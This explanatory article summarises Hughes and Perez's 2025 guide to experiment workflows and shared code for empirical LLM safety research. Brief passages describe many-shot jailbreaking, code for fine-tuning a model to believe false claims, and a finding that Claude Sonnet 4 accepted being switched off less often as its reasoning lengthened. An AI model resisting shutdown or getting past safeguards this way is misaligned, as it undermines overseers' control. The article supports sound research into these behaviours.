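# Hughes and Perez's 2025 advice on tools and workflow for empirical AI safety research

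## What did Hughes and Perez publish, and what did they say slows projects down?

John Hughes and Ethan Perez published *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* on the forum LessWrong on 20 January 2025, together with two repositories of code for other researchers to build on. It is a practical guide to running experiments on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. They wrote it for empirical LLM safety researchers, who test the safety-relevant behaviour of these models by prompting them, sampling their responses and sometimes training them further. A typical experiment might test whether a particular wording gets a model past its safeguards. Hughes and Perez want to increase what they call experiment velocity, or how quickly a researcher gets from an idea to an informative result.

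Hughes did most of the writing. Before moving into safety research, he was a machine learning engineer at Speechmatics, a speech-recognition company in Cambridge, England. In the summer of 2023 he joined MATS, a mentorship programme for new AI safety researchers, with Perez as his mentor. When the guide came out, he was an independent researcher and still collaborating with Perez. According to his MATS profile page, *John Hughes*, he now works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Perez leads a research team there.

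MATS pairs newcomers (once "scholars", now "fellows") with experienced mentors for a few months of full-time research. Over four years it has taken on 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors, by the count in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. It scheduled its autumn 2026 round for ten weeks in Berkeley and London, from 28 September to 4 December. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, hand in a research plan halfway through and present their work at the end. They can also apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. Perez mentors in a group with other Anthropic staff. Fellows in that group hear project pitches at the start, then get about a week to try projects out before they state their preferences. The mentors want "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly", according to MATS's *Anthropic* page.

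Hughes and Perez wrote the guide while they were trying out the two repositories with the seventh MATS cohort. They wrote it for new researchers, especially people about to start the programme. They expected experienced experimenters to know much of the content already and pointed them to the list of tools, which is the second of the guide's four parts. The first part gives advice on the terminal (the window in which one types commands), the code editor, and Git, a program that records changes to code. The third covers planning and running experiments, with different habits for quick tests and for longer projects, and the fourth introduces the repositories.

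### From a question to a paper

In an interview with the researchers Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni, Perez said he often starts a project by trying out a hunch on a model for a day or less. He then writes up what happened and why it might matter, and sends the document to colleagues, whose comments help him decide whether to go on. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, an earlier post that the 2025 guide refers to, Perez (2024) calls the next stage the execution phase and estimates that it takes up the vast majority of a project. Writing the paper then takes two to four weeks or more, partly because writing up the main results tends to reveal missing experiments.

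The project Hughes worked on at MATS illustrates what execution involves. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked whether a judge supervising more knowledgeable models can get the truth from them by making two of them argue. To create this knowledge gap, the team used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories and showed the story to the debaters but not to the judge. Each debater defended one of two answers for three rounds, and the judge then picked an answer.

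The idea can be described in a paragraph, but to test it the team had to select questions that were hard but unambiguous, build a tool that checked the debaters' quotations against the story, and write and tune prompts for debaters and judges. They tried five models as debaters. Model judges favoured longer arguments, so the team set word limits. The judges also favoured one position in the transcript over the other, so the team had every debate judged twice, with the speakers swapped.

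Such a design quickly produces a lot of model output. In the main test, each debater drafted sixteen versions of every argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. With two debaters and three rounds, that is 96 drafts per question, or 38,400 for the 400 questions in one test set, before any judging. The drafts come from API calls, which are requests a program sends to a model hosted elsewhere. In a separate tournament of 20 debaters, the team used the Swiss format common in chess, so each debater played four matches instead of nineteen.

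The team then recruited 30 human judges, kept 21 after a training and testing phase, spent five weeks refining the set-up with them, and ran the final test over another four weeks. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements, only 953 of them in the final test. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, against 60% for a naive baseline without it, and model judges reached 76%, against 48%. Afterwards the team read the transcript of every case a human judge got wrong. Hughes ran the experiments with model judges and led the infrastructure work, while Perez advised and suggested experiments. The paper had ten authors and won a best-paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, so it is not a typical MATS project. A project without human judges would skip those nine weeks but still involve most of the other chores.

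### Why speed matters to them

In the 2024 post, Perez argues for speed because in this kind of research there are often many reasonable-sounding ideas and no good way to tell which will work, so the fifth or the twentieth may be the first to succeed. Someone who tests one idea per working day gets to the twentieth in four weeks, while testing one a week takes twenty weeks, longer than the main MATS programme. He also thinks that people who run more experiments get better at choosing them.

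Perez borrows a rule from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt: "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate". With language models, the fastest test can be a single message typed into a phone, when the alternative might be a large training run. Perez estimates that always looking for the quickest informative test yields at least ten times as much information per unit of time. He does not explain the figure, which seems to be a rough impression.

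The 2024 post opens with a weighted list of what Perez looks for in a collaborator. The first two rows below make up one heading, "getting ideas to work quickly", which has a weight of 70%. Hughes and Perez cite that number near the top of the 2025 guide as a reason to know one's tools.

| Criterion | Weight | What doing well looks like to Perez |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation speed | 45% | You agree on an idea one day and report the next day whether it worked |
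| Getting things to work | 25% | You find out why a method fails, fix it, and choose sensible next steps between meetings |
| Day-to-day direction | 10% | You bring well-ranked proposals for the coming week |
| High-level direction | 10% | You spot important questions and turn up with a working prototype |
| Clear communication | 5% | Others understand your plots and messages with little back-and-forth |
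| Other | 5% | You help teammates, take feedback well, and point out what could improve |

Perez calls the weights rough and limits them to his own kind of work, highly experimental research on LLMs, excluding interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, commented on the 2025 guide that he had shared it with the people he mentors. He warned that not all of it applies to his field, because the wait between experiments there is often a few minutes or even seconds.

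Perez often chooses the direction himself when he works with junior collaborators, so he gives more weight to execution when he judges them. The weights therefore best describe a good junior partner for a mentor like him. Direction should presumably get more than 20% of the weight for a researcher who has to find the questions alone. Perez says that the bar is high and that he met some of the criteria only recently, after five years of research. Six months into his career, he says, he was still bad at implementing things quickly. He expects most people to reach a good or great level within 6 to 18 months of deliberate practice.

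One commenter on the interview described Perez's way of choosing projects as starting from whatever seems quick and easy and listening to what other people talk about. The commenter expected this to produce publications reliably but change very little, because someone else would have done similar work anyway. Perez replied that they probably disagree about whether a lack of ideas or a lack of execution holds alignment research back. That seems to be the central disagreement, because the person who answers questions fastest contributes most when good questions are plentiful, but speed mainly gets a researcher to unimportant answers sooner when they are scarce. The advice on speed cannot resolve this, and Perez says in the 2024 post that project selection is important but a separate matter.

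### What slows projects down

In both posts, Hughes and Perez draw on memories of their own work and, in Perez's case, of supervising many junior researchers. They give no counts of delays, no time logs, and no comparison between projects that followed their advice and projects that did not. A supervisor who sees many beginners make the same mistake is well placed to notice it, but no one can tell from memory which cause of delay wastes the most time. Hughes and Perez also hold some of their claims much more firmly than others.

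Hughes and Perez motivate their shared code by observing that most empirical alignment work has no standard template, meaning a ready-made project folder with sensible defaults. They think this "probably" slows new researchers down a lot, because each of them rebuilds what others have already built. It may also lead newcomers into decisions about their code that "they might not notice are slowing them down". Both claims are conjecture, and among the more tentative that Hughes and Perez make. The second would be hard to establish even by asking newcomers, since they would not have noticed the slowdown.

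Hughes and Perez say that in projects they took part in, many bugs came to light once the team started reviewing each other's core code. They warn that a single bug could force a team to rerun days or weeks of results, though they name no project that lost that much time. The warning is plausible given the debate project, where an error in the code that passes the story to the debaters would have spoiled every argument that depended on it. Hughes and Perez also call notebooks "notorious for bugs". In a notebook, a researcher runs short pieces of code one at a time, and if the pieces run out of order, the results can depend on leftovers from an earlier attempt.

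Moving code between machines also slows projects down. Researchers often write code on a laptop and run it on a rented machine. Some transfer each change by uploading it to GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and then downloading it to the rented machine. Hughes and Perez call this inefficient because researchers must repeat the process each time they test a new fix. A bug that takes ten attempts to fix, for instance, requires ten uploads and ten downloads. Hughes and Perez don't describe a specific case of time lost this way.

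The other delay arises in teams, when pull requests sit unmerged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that others can review before it becomes part of the common version. Until it is merged, people keep working with old code, and their changes start to conflict. Hughes and Perez urge the teams they work with to treat merging as a top priority, which suggests that they have seen slow merging cause problems, though they give no example.

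Hughes and Perez say that a badly chosen next experiment wastes time no matter how smooth the code is. They give no example, but the questions they want researchers to ask beforehand suggest they mean experiments that no longer bear on the research question, that change too many things at once, or whose result would teach nobody anything. In the interview, Perez describes losing time to a poor choice of method in his own work. He was paying a contractor, Surge, to have people write test questions that would show whether models express undesirable aims such as seeking power, and each exchange took about a week. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get a language model to write the questions instead, and by the end of the weekend he had working evaluations.

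Several other warnings are about slow feedback. In the 2024 post, Perez sets a limit of about 16 hours for any experiment that a researcher runs often. He presents this as a rule of thumb from practice and says that longer runs are almost never worth it. A 16-hour experiment can run overnight and leave eight hours for reading the result and preparing the next one. A 30-hour experiment started at six on Monday evening finishes at midnight on Tuesday, so the researcher reads the result on Wednesday morning and gets half as many results per week.

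Perez treats a month of preparation before the first experiment as a red flag, but allows that some ideas are worth it. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their responses, which he guesses took OpenAI many months of staff time to get working.

In Perez's experience, researchers often lose months to projects that make some progress but never produce a clear result, so there is always a reason to continue. Splitting their time makes things worse for beginners. Perez estimates that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project produces close to nothing, because meetings, reading and keeping track of the code take up those hours, while 30 hours leaves about ten for real progress. He uses these numbers to illustrate the fixed amount of time a project takes each week, and did not measure them.

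The remaining causes concern how the researcher and mentor work together, which Perez knows from long experience as a mentor. His collaborators can book a call with him whenever they like, but in the 2024 post he says that most do so too rarely and basically nobody has ever done so too often. Without extra calls, researchers get feedback mainly at the weekly meeting and can spend days on something the mentor would have advised against. This cause has better support than most of the others, because one of Perez's fellows in Astra, another mentorship programme, confirmed in a comment that Perez's collaborators there and at MATS "routinely underbook meetings".

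Perez finds that he often can't interpret a result when a written update leaves out even one or two details about how the experiment was run. He supervises many projects and forgets the specifics of each. After he asks for the missing detail, he may not see the answer for another 12 hours or more, so someone working on a daily cycle may have to choose the next overnight experiment without his advice.

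## How do they recommend running an experiment, from first test to full project?

Hughes and Perez recommend starting in de-risk mode, their name for quick, rough work to find out whether an idea is any good. If the idea proves good, it can move into extended project mode, where a team maintains, tests and reviews the code.

| | De-risk mode | Extended project mode |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer a pressing question fast | Produce results that a team can repeat and build on |
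| Code | Notebooks, copied freely | Scripts and shared modules |
| Review | Frequent talk about goals and next steps, little code review | Code review for anything central |
| Automatic checks | Few or none | Tests, plus checks that run whenever someone records a change in Git |

Perez does about 75% of his work in de-risk mode. Many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, began as a notebook of about 50 lines. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, similarly distinguishes between "individual sprint mode" and "standard mode" in its Engineering Guide. Hughes and Perez chose other names because much of their research stays in de-risk mode for a long time. Apollo's *Sample project*, a template built on that guide, illustrates the stricter approach with one command that checks the code's formatting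 and data types and another that runs its tests.

The guide recommends leaving de-risk mode once the idea has held up and the work is about to need more collaborators or a lot of computing. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez instead favours speed until poor code is noticeably slowing the project down, and only then improves the code. The second rule seems more useful to someone working alone, who may never gain a collaborator but can still lose track of work spread across many notebooks. Some projects skip de-risk mode because they need a lot of infrastructure from the start, or because earlier work has already answered the basic question.

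### Cheap methods first

Sycophancy makes a convenient worked example. Chua and Hughes, in *Tips On Empirical Research Slides*, define it as giving responses that match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model gives up a correct answer because the user believes a wrong one, and whether anything reduces this. (The experiment and its figures are illustrative.) Perez's 2024 post sets out an order in which to try methods:

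1. **Chat.** Send 10 to 100 messages to various models and rewrite the prompt in response to their mistakes. Here, the researcher asks factual questions and volunteers wrong answers.
2. **Examples in the prompt.** Add one to ten good examples by hand, then as many as a larger set of labelled data allows. These would show an assistant politely correcting a user.
3. **Best-of-N sampling.** Draw N responses to the same prompt and let a classifier or another model pick the best. Perez considers 8 all right and 100 great.
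4. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Train the model further on chosen examples.
5. **Reinforcement learning.** Train the model by rewarding the responses that score well. Perez calls this generally a last resort, because it takes more time and computing and needs more complicated code.

He would skip a step only for a very strong reason, partly because of cost and partly because the cheap steps test things that the expensive ones depend on. Best-of-N sampling shows what high-scoring responses look like before anyone trains on the score. If the classifier rewards contradicting the user even when the user is right, a researcher can see that in a handful of selected responses. With reinforcement learning, the researcher might notice the same flaw only after a long run had produced an argumentative model. Perez adds that best-of-N often matches or beats reinforcement learning on the reward.

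A commenter on the 2025 guide recommends much the same order, using examples in the prompt to get a sense of what training on similar examples would do. This can only be a rough test, since a model may learn things from thousands of examples that it does not learn from ten. So a failed prompt is weaker evidence against an idea than a successful prompt is for it.

The commenter's most useful advice on fine-tuning is to try several learning rates. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model's internal numbers, and a bad value can make a good idea look like a failure. If 0.0001 seemed likely to work, the commenter would try at least 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003, then adjust. The commenter would also train on at least 1,000 examples before giving up. Perez suggests checking that the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) on held-out test data falls below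 what random guessing would give. For a question with two options, random guessing gives a loss of −log(0.5), or about 0.69.

### Fitting the experiment into a night

Perez generally wants some experiment running at all times, and he limits frequent ones to about 16 hours so that they can run overnight. When a run is too long, he suggests a smaller model, a shorter prompt or shorter responses. He also cuts large test sets to 1,000 items or even 300. The lower figure comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, where some experiments needed at least 300 items to show clean trends.

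Chua and Hughes recommend a formula for error bars that can be used to calculate how much precision this gives up. For a rate *p* measured on *N* items, the standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*N*), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. At a rate of 50%, the margin is 5.7 percentage points with 300 items and 3.1 with 1,000. The margin on the difference between two such rates, measured on separate samples, is about 8 points with 300 items each and 4.4 with 1,000. So 300 questions are plenty to find out whether a model is highly sycophantic, but too few to show that one model is five points worse than another. Chua and Hughes call the formula a heuristic because it leaves out variation from random seeds and the wording of the prompt.

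### Planning the sycophancy test

Before starting an experiment, Hughes and Perez ask what result they expect and whether learning it would be useful. Finding that a model keeps its answer to 2 + 2 when challenged would teach them little, so the sycophancy test needs questions on which the model is usually right but not certain. They also ask how the experiment serves the research question, whether it is the highest priority, and, close to a deadline, whether it would add much to the paper.

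They also ask whether to begin with a single model and dataset, which here might mean 50 questions in a notebook, and whether the experiment changes too many things at once. If the imaginary user sounds certain and also claims to be a professor, the researcher can't tell which of the two swayed the model.

If the pilot looks promising, the researcher could move to 1,000 questions and two models, with five versions of each question. The user gives no opinion in the first version, tentatively suggests a wrong answer in the second, confidently suggests it in the third, and suggests the right answer in the fourth. The fifth repeats the first word for word. Models often respond differently to the same prompt, so some answers will change without any pressure from the user, and the repeat measures how many. This tests a boring explanation for changed answers, and *My Research Process*, an essay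 on doing research sceptically, gives untested boring explanations as one of the most common reasons its author dismisses papers. The full run needs 10,000 API calls (1,000 questions × 5 versions × 2 models).

### Folders, scripts and records

Hughes and Perez keep the scripts and notebooks for each experiment in a folder of their own. The folder name starts with the date, written year first so that folders sort in order, and numbers on the files show the order in which to run them. The sycophancy test might look like this:

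```
experiments/maria/260914_sycophancy_v1/
    1_get_responses.sh
    2_extract_answers.sh
    3_analyse_changes.ipynb
```

They tell researchers not to worry about duplication in these folders, even if only a file path differs from the last experiment. The copy preserves the exact settings, so the team can repeat the experiment months later when a reviewer asks about it. Collaborators can also look up what someone ran without asking. All the code can stay in the folder in de-risk mode, but in extended project mode the central functions move to a shared part of the codebase and the folder keeps only short scripts, settings and analysis.

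The short scripts call longer Python programs and pass them settings as command-line arguments, which are values typed after a program's name. The researcher can use `--n_questions 20` to test the whole sycophancy pipeline in about a minute before running all 1,000 questions. The `--model` argument lets the same program run on both models in parallel.

Each program writes a jsonl file, a text file with one complete record per line. A record from the first script might read:

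```
{"id": 417, "version": "wrong_tentative", "correct": "C",
 "suggested": "B", "response": "You suggested B, but it is C."}
```

(It would take up a single line in the file.) The second script reads this file, adds a field for the answer the model chose, and saves a new file. Hughes and Perez's template repository works this way. In the copy in EmilRyd's *distilled-alignment*, one script collects responses to harmful requests, and the next adds a classifier's verdict while keeping all the earlier information. The notebook then loads the file into pandas, a Python library for tables, to filter and count.

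In *James' API LLM evaluations cookbook library*, thejaminator describes a similar workflow that differs in some details. He also stores data as jsonl but prefers Python scripts to complicated shell files. He uses pandas only for the final calculations because people and coding agents can't easily tell what a pandas table contains. These choices are mostly a matter of taste, though his objection has some force when several people share the code.

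The commenter under the guide also has two habits that suit this set-up. They write each slow step as a separate program, so that a person can check the output before the next step begins. They also make a script reach the places where it might crash as early as possible. For example, if training tends to fail on its first step after two minutes of data preparation, saving the prepared data avoids a two-minute wait for each attempted fix.

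### What caching saves, and how a seed can undo it

Suppose the 10,000-call run makes 1,000 calls an hour at one cent each, and the connection fails after 6,000 calls. If the program has cached each response on disk, a rerun requests only the remaining 4,000. Otherwise, the researcher loses six hours of responses that cost $60 and has to start again.

| Illustrative rerun | New calls | Further time | Further cost |
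|---|---|---|---|
| No cache | 10,000 | 10 hours | $100 |
| Cache, same prompts | 4,000 | 4 hours | $40 |
| Cache, new random seed | about 8,800 | about 9 hours | about $88 |

The random seed in the last row is the number from which a program generates its "random" choices, and the same seed gives the same choices. If the script draws its 1,000 questions from a pool of 5,000 and stops after finishing all ten calls for 600 of them, restarting with a new seed draws a different 1,000. Only about 120 of the 600 finished questions will be among them, so the cache supplies about 1,200 responses instead of 6,000. If the seed also determines the order of the answer options, most of those 1,200 no longer match either.

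Hughes and Perez treat reproducibility as a condition for caching, so they recommend keeping data splits and settings the same from one run to the next. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, reuses a response only if the model, prompt, settings and available tools are all identical, according to its documentation, UK AISI's *Caching*. The commenter warns that Python's random generator may start from a different value on every run, even if nobody changes the code, when it is seeded with something other than a number or a piece of text.

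Caching can also spoil the experiment. The fifth version of each question repeats the first word for word, so a simple cache would return the stored response and the model would appear perfectly consistent. Inspect avoids this by also comparing the repetition number, provided the researcher sets up the repeat as a repetition. A provider can also point the same model name at a newer version, so a resumed run could mix responses from a model and its successor. UK AISI recommends using full model names that include the version's date to prevent this.

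Hughes and Perez suggest saving the identifier of the exact code version with the results, or even a copy of the whole codebase. Even a perfect set-up won't reproduce every response, since hosted models' output can vary at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) lists this variation, along with undisclosed training data and changing models, among the obstacles to repeating such studies.

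### Reading the results

Suppose the first model answers 800 of the 1,000 questions correctly when the user gives no opinion. When the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, the model switches to it on 200 of those 800 questions, or 25%, with a margin of error of 3 points. When asked the neutral question again, it switches to the same wrong answer only 16 times, or 2%, so this looks like clear sycophancy.

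It could also be a bug. Record 417 above contains the response "You suggested B, but it is C." A program that takes the first answer letter it finds will record B and count the correction as agreement with the user. This error would appear almost only when the user has made a suggestion, which is the pattern the researcher hoped to find. Neither the error bars nor the repeated question would reveal it, but anyone who read twenty of the 200 responses would probably notice it.

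The commenter's first tip is to save the training or evaluation data and look at it. Reiter (2025), in *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, thinks that spending an hour or two looking at random data, model outputs and evaluation results can catch a lot of problems. leogao, in *leogao's Shortform*, assumes an 80% chance that a surprising result in one's own experiment is a bug, until proven otherwise. That figure is a rule of thumb, but it is a good reason to look for bugs before looking for theories.

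The commenter advises shuffling every dataset, including one used only for testing, because the first 300 items of an unshuffled file are not a random sample. If the sycophancy questions are sorted by subject, the first 300 might all be about chemistry.

Many of the teams around Hughes and Perez log their experiments in a shared table, with a row for each experiment showing its name, tags, status, the people involved and the date of the last update. Each row opens a page where they add figures and thoughts as they go. The pages can be messy as long as close collaborators can follow them, and the teams later draw on them for slides and the paper. Perez keeps his log as a running document of plots and observations. The log for the sycophancy test should probably also include the wordings that failed, so that nobody tries them again.

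Hughes and Perez focus code review on code that many results depend on, such as the program that extracts answers. They would have all the core contributors review a change to that program. They prefer small pull requests because reviewers rarely check large numbers of new files thoroughly. If a pull request contains only notebooks and experiment scripts, its author will often approve and merge it immediately. Notebooks are also awkward to review. *Cachy* (2025), a post from the software company AnswerAI, describes how changing model responses clutter the comparison between two versions of a notebook. Hughes and Perez use a tool that strips the outputs before saving.

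### Copied code and research that never leaves the notebook

Letting researchers copy code freely is the riskiest part of this advice. If the researcher copies the faulty answer extractor into four notebooks and then fixes one, the other three keep producing wrong numbers. Hughes and Perez know that notebooks tend to contain bugs, and they rely on the switch of mode to catch them, because rewriting a notebook as maintained code often exposes errors before the team commits major resources to the idea.

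Rewriting the code can catch a bug that made an idea look good, but not one that made an idea look bad, since nobody rewrites the code of an experiment that seems to have failed. If the extractor had missed real surrenders instead, the researcher might have dropped sycophancy after 50 questions and never found out. Perez does 75% of his work in de-risk mode, so he presumably accepts some losses like this in order to try more ideas. Reading the outputs takes little enough effort to do in either mode and seems the best protection for early work, though it is less prominent in the guide than in the comment.

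Neel Nanda says that interpretability experiments often finish within minutes, which makes overnight runs less useful, and that almost an entire project often stays in de-risk mode. Interpretability researchers can still use the questions, the dated folders and the habit of reading data, but they cannot count on a later rewrite to catch the bugs.

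## Which tools and shared code do they recommend, and how has the code been used?

Hughes and Perez name dozens of programs and advise readers not to adopt them all at once. Some, such as a time tracker and a clipboard manager, have little to do with research. The ones below relate most directly to running experiments.

| Job | Tool | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a program running on a remote machine | tmux, which keeps terminal sessions alive in the background | An overnight run that would otherwise die with the connection |
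| Set up a new machine | Dotfiles, a stored set of configuration files | Redoing one's settings and shortcuts by hand |
| Edit code where it runs | The code editor's remote extension | An upload and a download for every attempted fix |
| Check code before Git records it | Pre-commit hooks | Syntax errors and untidy code reaching colleagues |
| Install Python packages | uv | Waiting, and learning several older programs |
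| Train or run open models | RunPod, which rents out GPUs | Buying hardware |
| Send a big job to a hosted model | OpenAI's and Anthropic's batch APIs | Money |

A commenter points out that the standard commands `nohup` and `disown` also keep a program running after the connection drops. With those commands, the researcher has to send the program's output to a log file, whereas tmux restores the same screen. Hughes and Perez often leave experiments running overnight in many tmux panes, and tmux seems worth its awkward default shortcuts for that use.

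Dotfiles are useful because a rented machine usually starts without the researcher's tools and settings. Hughes shares his own, which install tmux and a more convenient command line and define aliases (short names for long commands).

Hughes and Perez say uv is 10 to 100 times as fast as pip, Python's usual installer, so an installation that takes two minutes with pip would take about 1 to 12 seconds with uv. That saves little time on most days. The larger benefit is probably that uv also replaces two other programs, one that manages Python versions and one that keeps each project's packages separate.

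Hughes and Perez prefer RunPod for GPUs (the chips that train and run large models) because collaborators can share data there on a network drive, and because they found it reliable and cheaper than Google's or Microsoft's cloud. They acknowledge that their criticisms of two competitors are hearsay, and all these judgements date from January 2025. For an open model, they also suggest an endpoint hosted by Hugging Face. The endpoint shuts down after 15 minutes without requests, which avoids paying for an idle machine overnight.

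A batch API accepts many requests together and returns the responses later at a lower price. Hughes and Perez encourage collaborators to use one for overnight experiments. According to the documentation of *LMPortal*, a package by the GitHub user TianyiQ for running and training language models, batches halve the cost but take 24 to 48 hours. At that speed, a batch sent in the evening would not be back by morning. The debate experiment would be delayed more, because each round of arguments depends on the one before, so three rounds and a verdict would take at least four batches in a row. Batches therefore seem best for large, single-step runs whose results nobody needs the next day.

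### Many calls at once

A program that calls a hosted model spends nearly all its time waiting for replies, and it can send more requests while it waits. An experiment that needs 2,000 calls of 10 seconds each would take about five and a half hours if the program made them one at a time.

| Calls in progress | Time for 2,000 calls | Requests per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 hours | 6 |
| 10 | 33 minutes | 60 |
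| 200 | 100 seconds | 1,200 |
| 2,000 | 10 seconds | 12,000 |

Providers limit the number of requests per minute. If an account allows 600, the job takes at least 3 minutes and 20 seconds, no matter how many calls the program tries to run at once.

Some accounts also have a daily quota, which sending more requests at once does not raise. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs via Synthetic Document Finetuning*, an independent replication of an Anthropic study, the GitHub user RecreationalMath describes a limit of 10,000 requests a day. Checking 80,000 documents with one call each would take eight days. At 20 calls a second, each day's quota would run out in just over eight minutes. RecreationalMath advises checking only a sample, or looking up the quota before designing the experiment.

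Hughes and Perez call it very important to learn asyncio, the part of Python that handles many waiting tasks at once. It is easy to use asyncio without gaining anything, and the commenter whose tips appear in the previous section lists the usual mistake:

```
# One call at a time: 5.6 hours
for q in questions:
    answers.append(await ask(q))

# All calls started together
answers = await asyncio.gather(*[ask(q) for q in questions])
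```

`await` makes the loop pause until each response arrives. The second version starts all 2,000 calls immediately, so the researcher also needs a semaphore, a counter that limits how many run at a time.

In a comment on the guide, a reader with plenty of asyncio experience asked why anyone needs it for API calls. The reader used threads, which let the operating system run several parts of a program side by side, and found them just as good and more convenient because they don't need `await`. Another reader had recently switched from threads to asyncio. This reader was making cheap batch calls that could take hours and wanted many thousands of tasks waiting inside one program. At some point Python couldn't start a new thread, and the reader never worked out which limit was responsible.

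Hughes replied that the operating system has to start each thread and switch between them, which adds overhead each time. Python itself manages asyncio's tasks within a single thread and can handle tens of thousands of them. He often needs thousands of calls in progress, so for him asyncio is well worth learning.

Threads would be enough for the 200 calls in the example, though, because an ordinary laptop can run 200 of them. A researcher who already knows how to use threads would gain little by switching to asyncio. The stronger reason for a newcomer to learn asyncio may be that the shared libraries described below use it.

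### The library and the template

The first of the two repositories, safety-tooling, is a library for tasks that come up in most projects. A researcher can use it to call models from several companies in the same way, limit how many calls run at once, fill in prompt templates and fine-tune models. It also connects to Weights & Biases, a service that charts training progress. Hughes and Perez recommend contributing to the library as a way to practise code review and testing before applying to a company like Anthropic.

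The second repository, *safety-examples*, is the template. In its instructions, Hughes recommends that researchers start projects from a copy of it, even if they think they won't need the library. The copy includes configured pre-commit hooks and has safety-tooling as a submodule (a repository nested inside another). One Git command downloads the library into the project's folder, and two uv commands install it along with the packages it needs. After saving their API keys in a `.env` file, researchers can run the template's four examples. Three concern how models handle harmful requests, and the fourth measures accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks. New experiments go into dated folders next to the examples.

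Because the library is a submodule, its source code sits inside the project, and a researcher who finds a bug can fix it there, use the fix immediately and submit it as a pull request. The library keeps its tests and reviews, while the project's own code can stay as rough as a de-risking notebook. Git also records which version of the library each project uses, so later changes to the library don't alter old experiments. The drawback is that if the library misreads some model's responses, each project keeps the fault until somebody updates its copy.

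### How the code grew and who used it

Hughes, Daniel Paleka and colleagues published version 1.0.0 of *safety-research/safety-tooling* on 8 May 2025, and they list 71 merged pull requests in it from 14 accounts. Hughes made 24 of these and Paleka made 14, which together is slightly more than half. Four accounts made one each.

One of the 14 accounts belongs to Devin, an AI software engineering agent. It contributed four pull requests: tests for the code that calls models, instructions for running those tests, a small improvement to the file that held API keys, and support for some new models.

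Much of the list is upkeep. Seven pull request titles mention new models, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.1. One pull request fixes a broken example in the instructions, and another corrects how long the program waits before retrying a failed call to Anthropic. A shared library makes sense for this work because one person's fix helps everyone, but someone has to keep making the fixes. Version 1.0.0 is older than most of the models researchers test in late 2026, so anyone considering safety-tooling now has reason to check first that the current code supports the models they need.

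TianyiQ's *LMPortal* is the clearest case of outside use. It includes a copy of safety-tooling for calling hosted models, and TianyiQ thanks the developers of safety-tooling. TianyiQ also built further tools on top of it for training and grading, and a common interface that lets a coding agent, or a person typing answers, take a model's place. EmilRyd's *distilled-alignment* began as a copy of the template and still has the template's instructions on its front page.

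Other work has looser ties to the two repositories. Hughes and Perez also set up a GitHub organisation called safety-research, where MATS scholars working with Anthropic mentors could find and reuse each other's code. The organisation's website hosts examples from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), a paper on tasks where models do worse when they reason for longer. In one test, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. The team put the same questions to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, which is the sort of work safety-tooling is meant to simplify. The website connects the paper to the organisation, but doesn't show that the team used the library.

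RecreationalMath's replication reuses a different safety-research repository, false-facts, which contains code for training a model on synthetic documents to make it believe a false claim. The released tests of belief mostly assumed a hosted model, so RecreationalMath, who was training a small open one, wrote new tests. These gave invalid results in an experiment with a reasoning model, because the model often ran out of space before it finished reasoning and the program took the first A or B in the unfinished text as the answer. Every affected run scored exactly 0.55, the same as always answering A. RecreationalMath discarded the results, which had at first seemed confirmed because two GPU platforms gave identical numbers.

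A shared library can contain the same kind of bug, but more people can notice it. Reuse also depends on permission. The false-facts repository has no licence, so RecreationalMath published a description of the edits to it instead of the edited code. Hughes added a licence to safety-tooling before version 1.0.0.

MATS says on its 2026 page for empirical projects that the Anthropic mentors "generally share infrastructure to streamline the fellow experience". The page doesn't name the infrastructure, so it may or may not include safety-tooling. The public evidence of adoption is therefore modest: one package that includes the library, one project that began from the template, and several others from the same circle. This count excludes private research code, so actual use could be considerably wider.

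### Inspect, latteries and doing without

Hughes and Perez also recommend the main alternative to safety-tooling, the Inspect framework, which they say already does much of what safety-tooling does "and much more". In Inspect, the researcher describes a test as a task (the questions), a solver (how the model answers them) and a scorer (how to mark the answers). It supports agents that use tools and scoring by another model, and its log viewer shows every prompt and response. They think Inspect can speed up work significantly once a researcher has spent the time to learn it. They planned to use safety-tooling for things Inspect lacked and to expand the template with projects that use Inspect.

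Inspect supports new models. *Model Providers*, part of UK AISI's documentation for it, covers settings for GPT-5.5 Pro. Another safety tool, Petri, is open source. It uses one model to simulate situations for the model under test and another to score the transcripts for deception, sycophancy and similar behaviour. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and later handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders would see the results as neutral. Anthropic says Petri joins Inspect and other tools there. A researcher who wants a broad check for sycophancy might now start with Petri and write new code only for what it doesn't measure.

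James Chua takes nearly the opposite approach with latteries. Chua, who writes as thejaminator, says that a single file contains 99% of the logic he uses, and he invites others to copy it into their own projects. The file handles caching, retries, parallel calls and different models. He calls latteries a library and "not a framework" because he dislikes frameworks that make people write special settings files before anything runs. He wants a call to a model to look like ordinary Python. Researchers can read the whole file before relying on it, but they have to copy it again to get later fixes.

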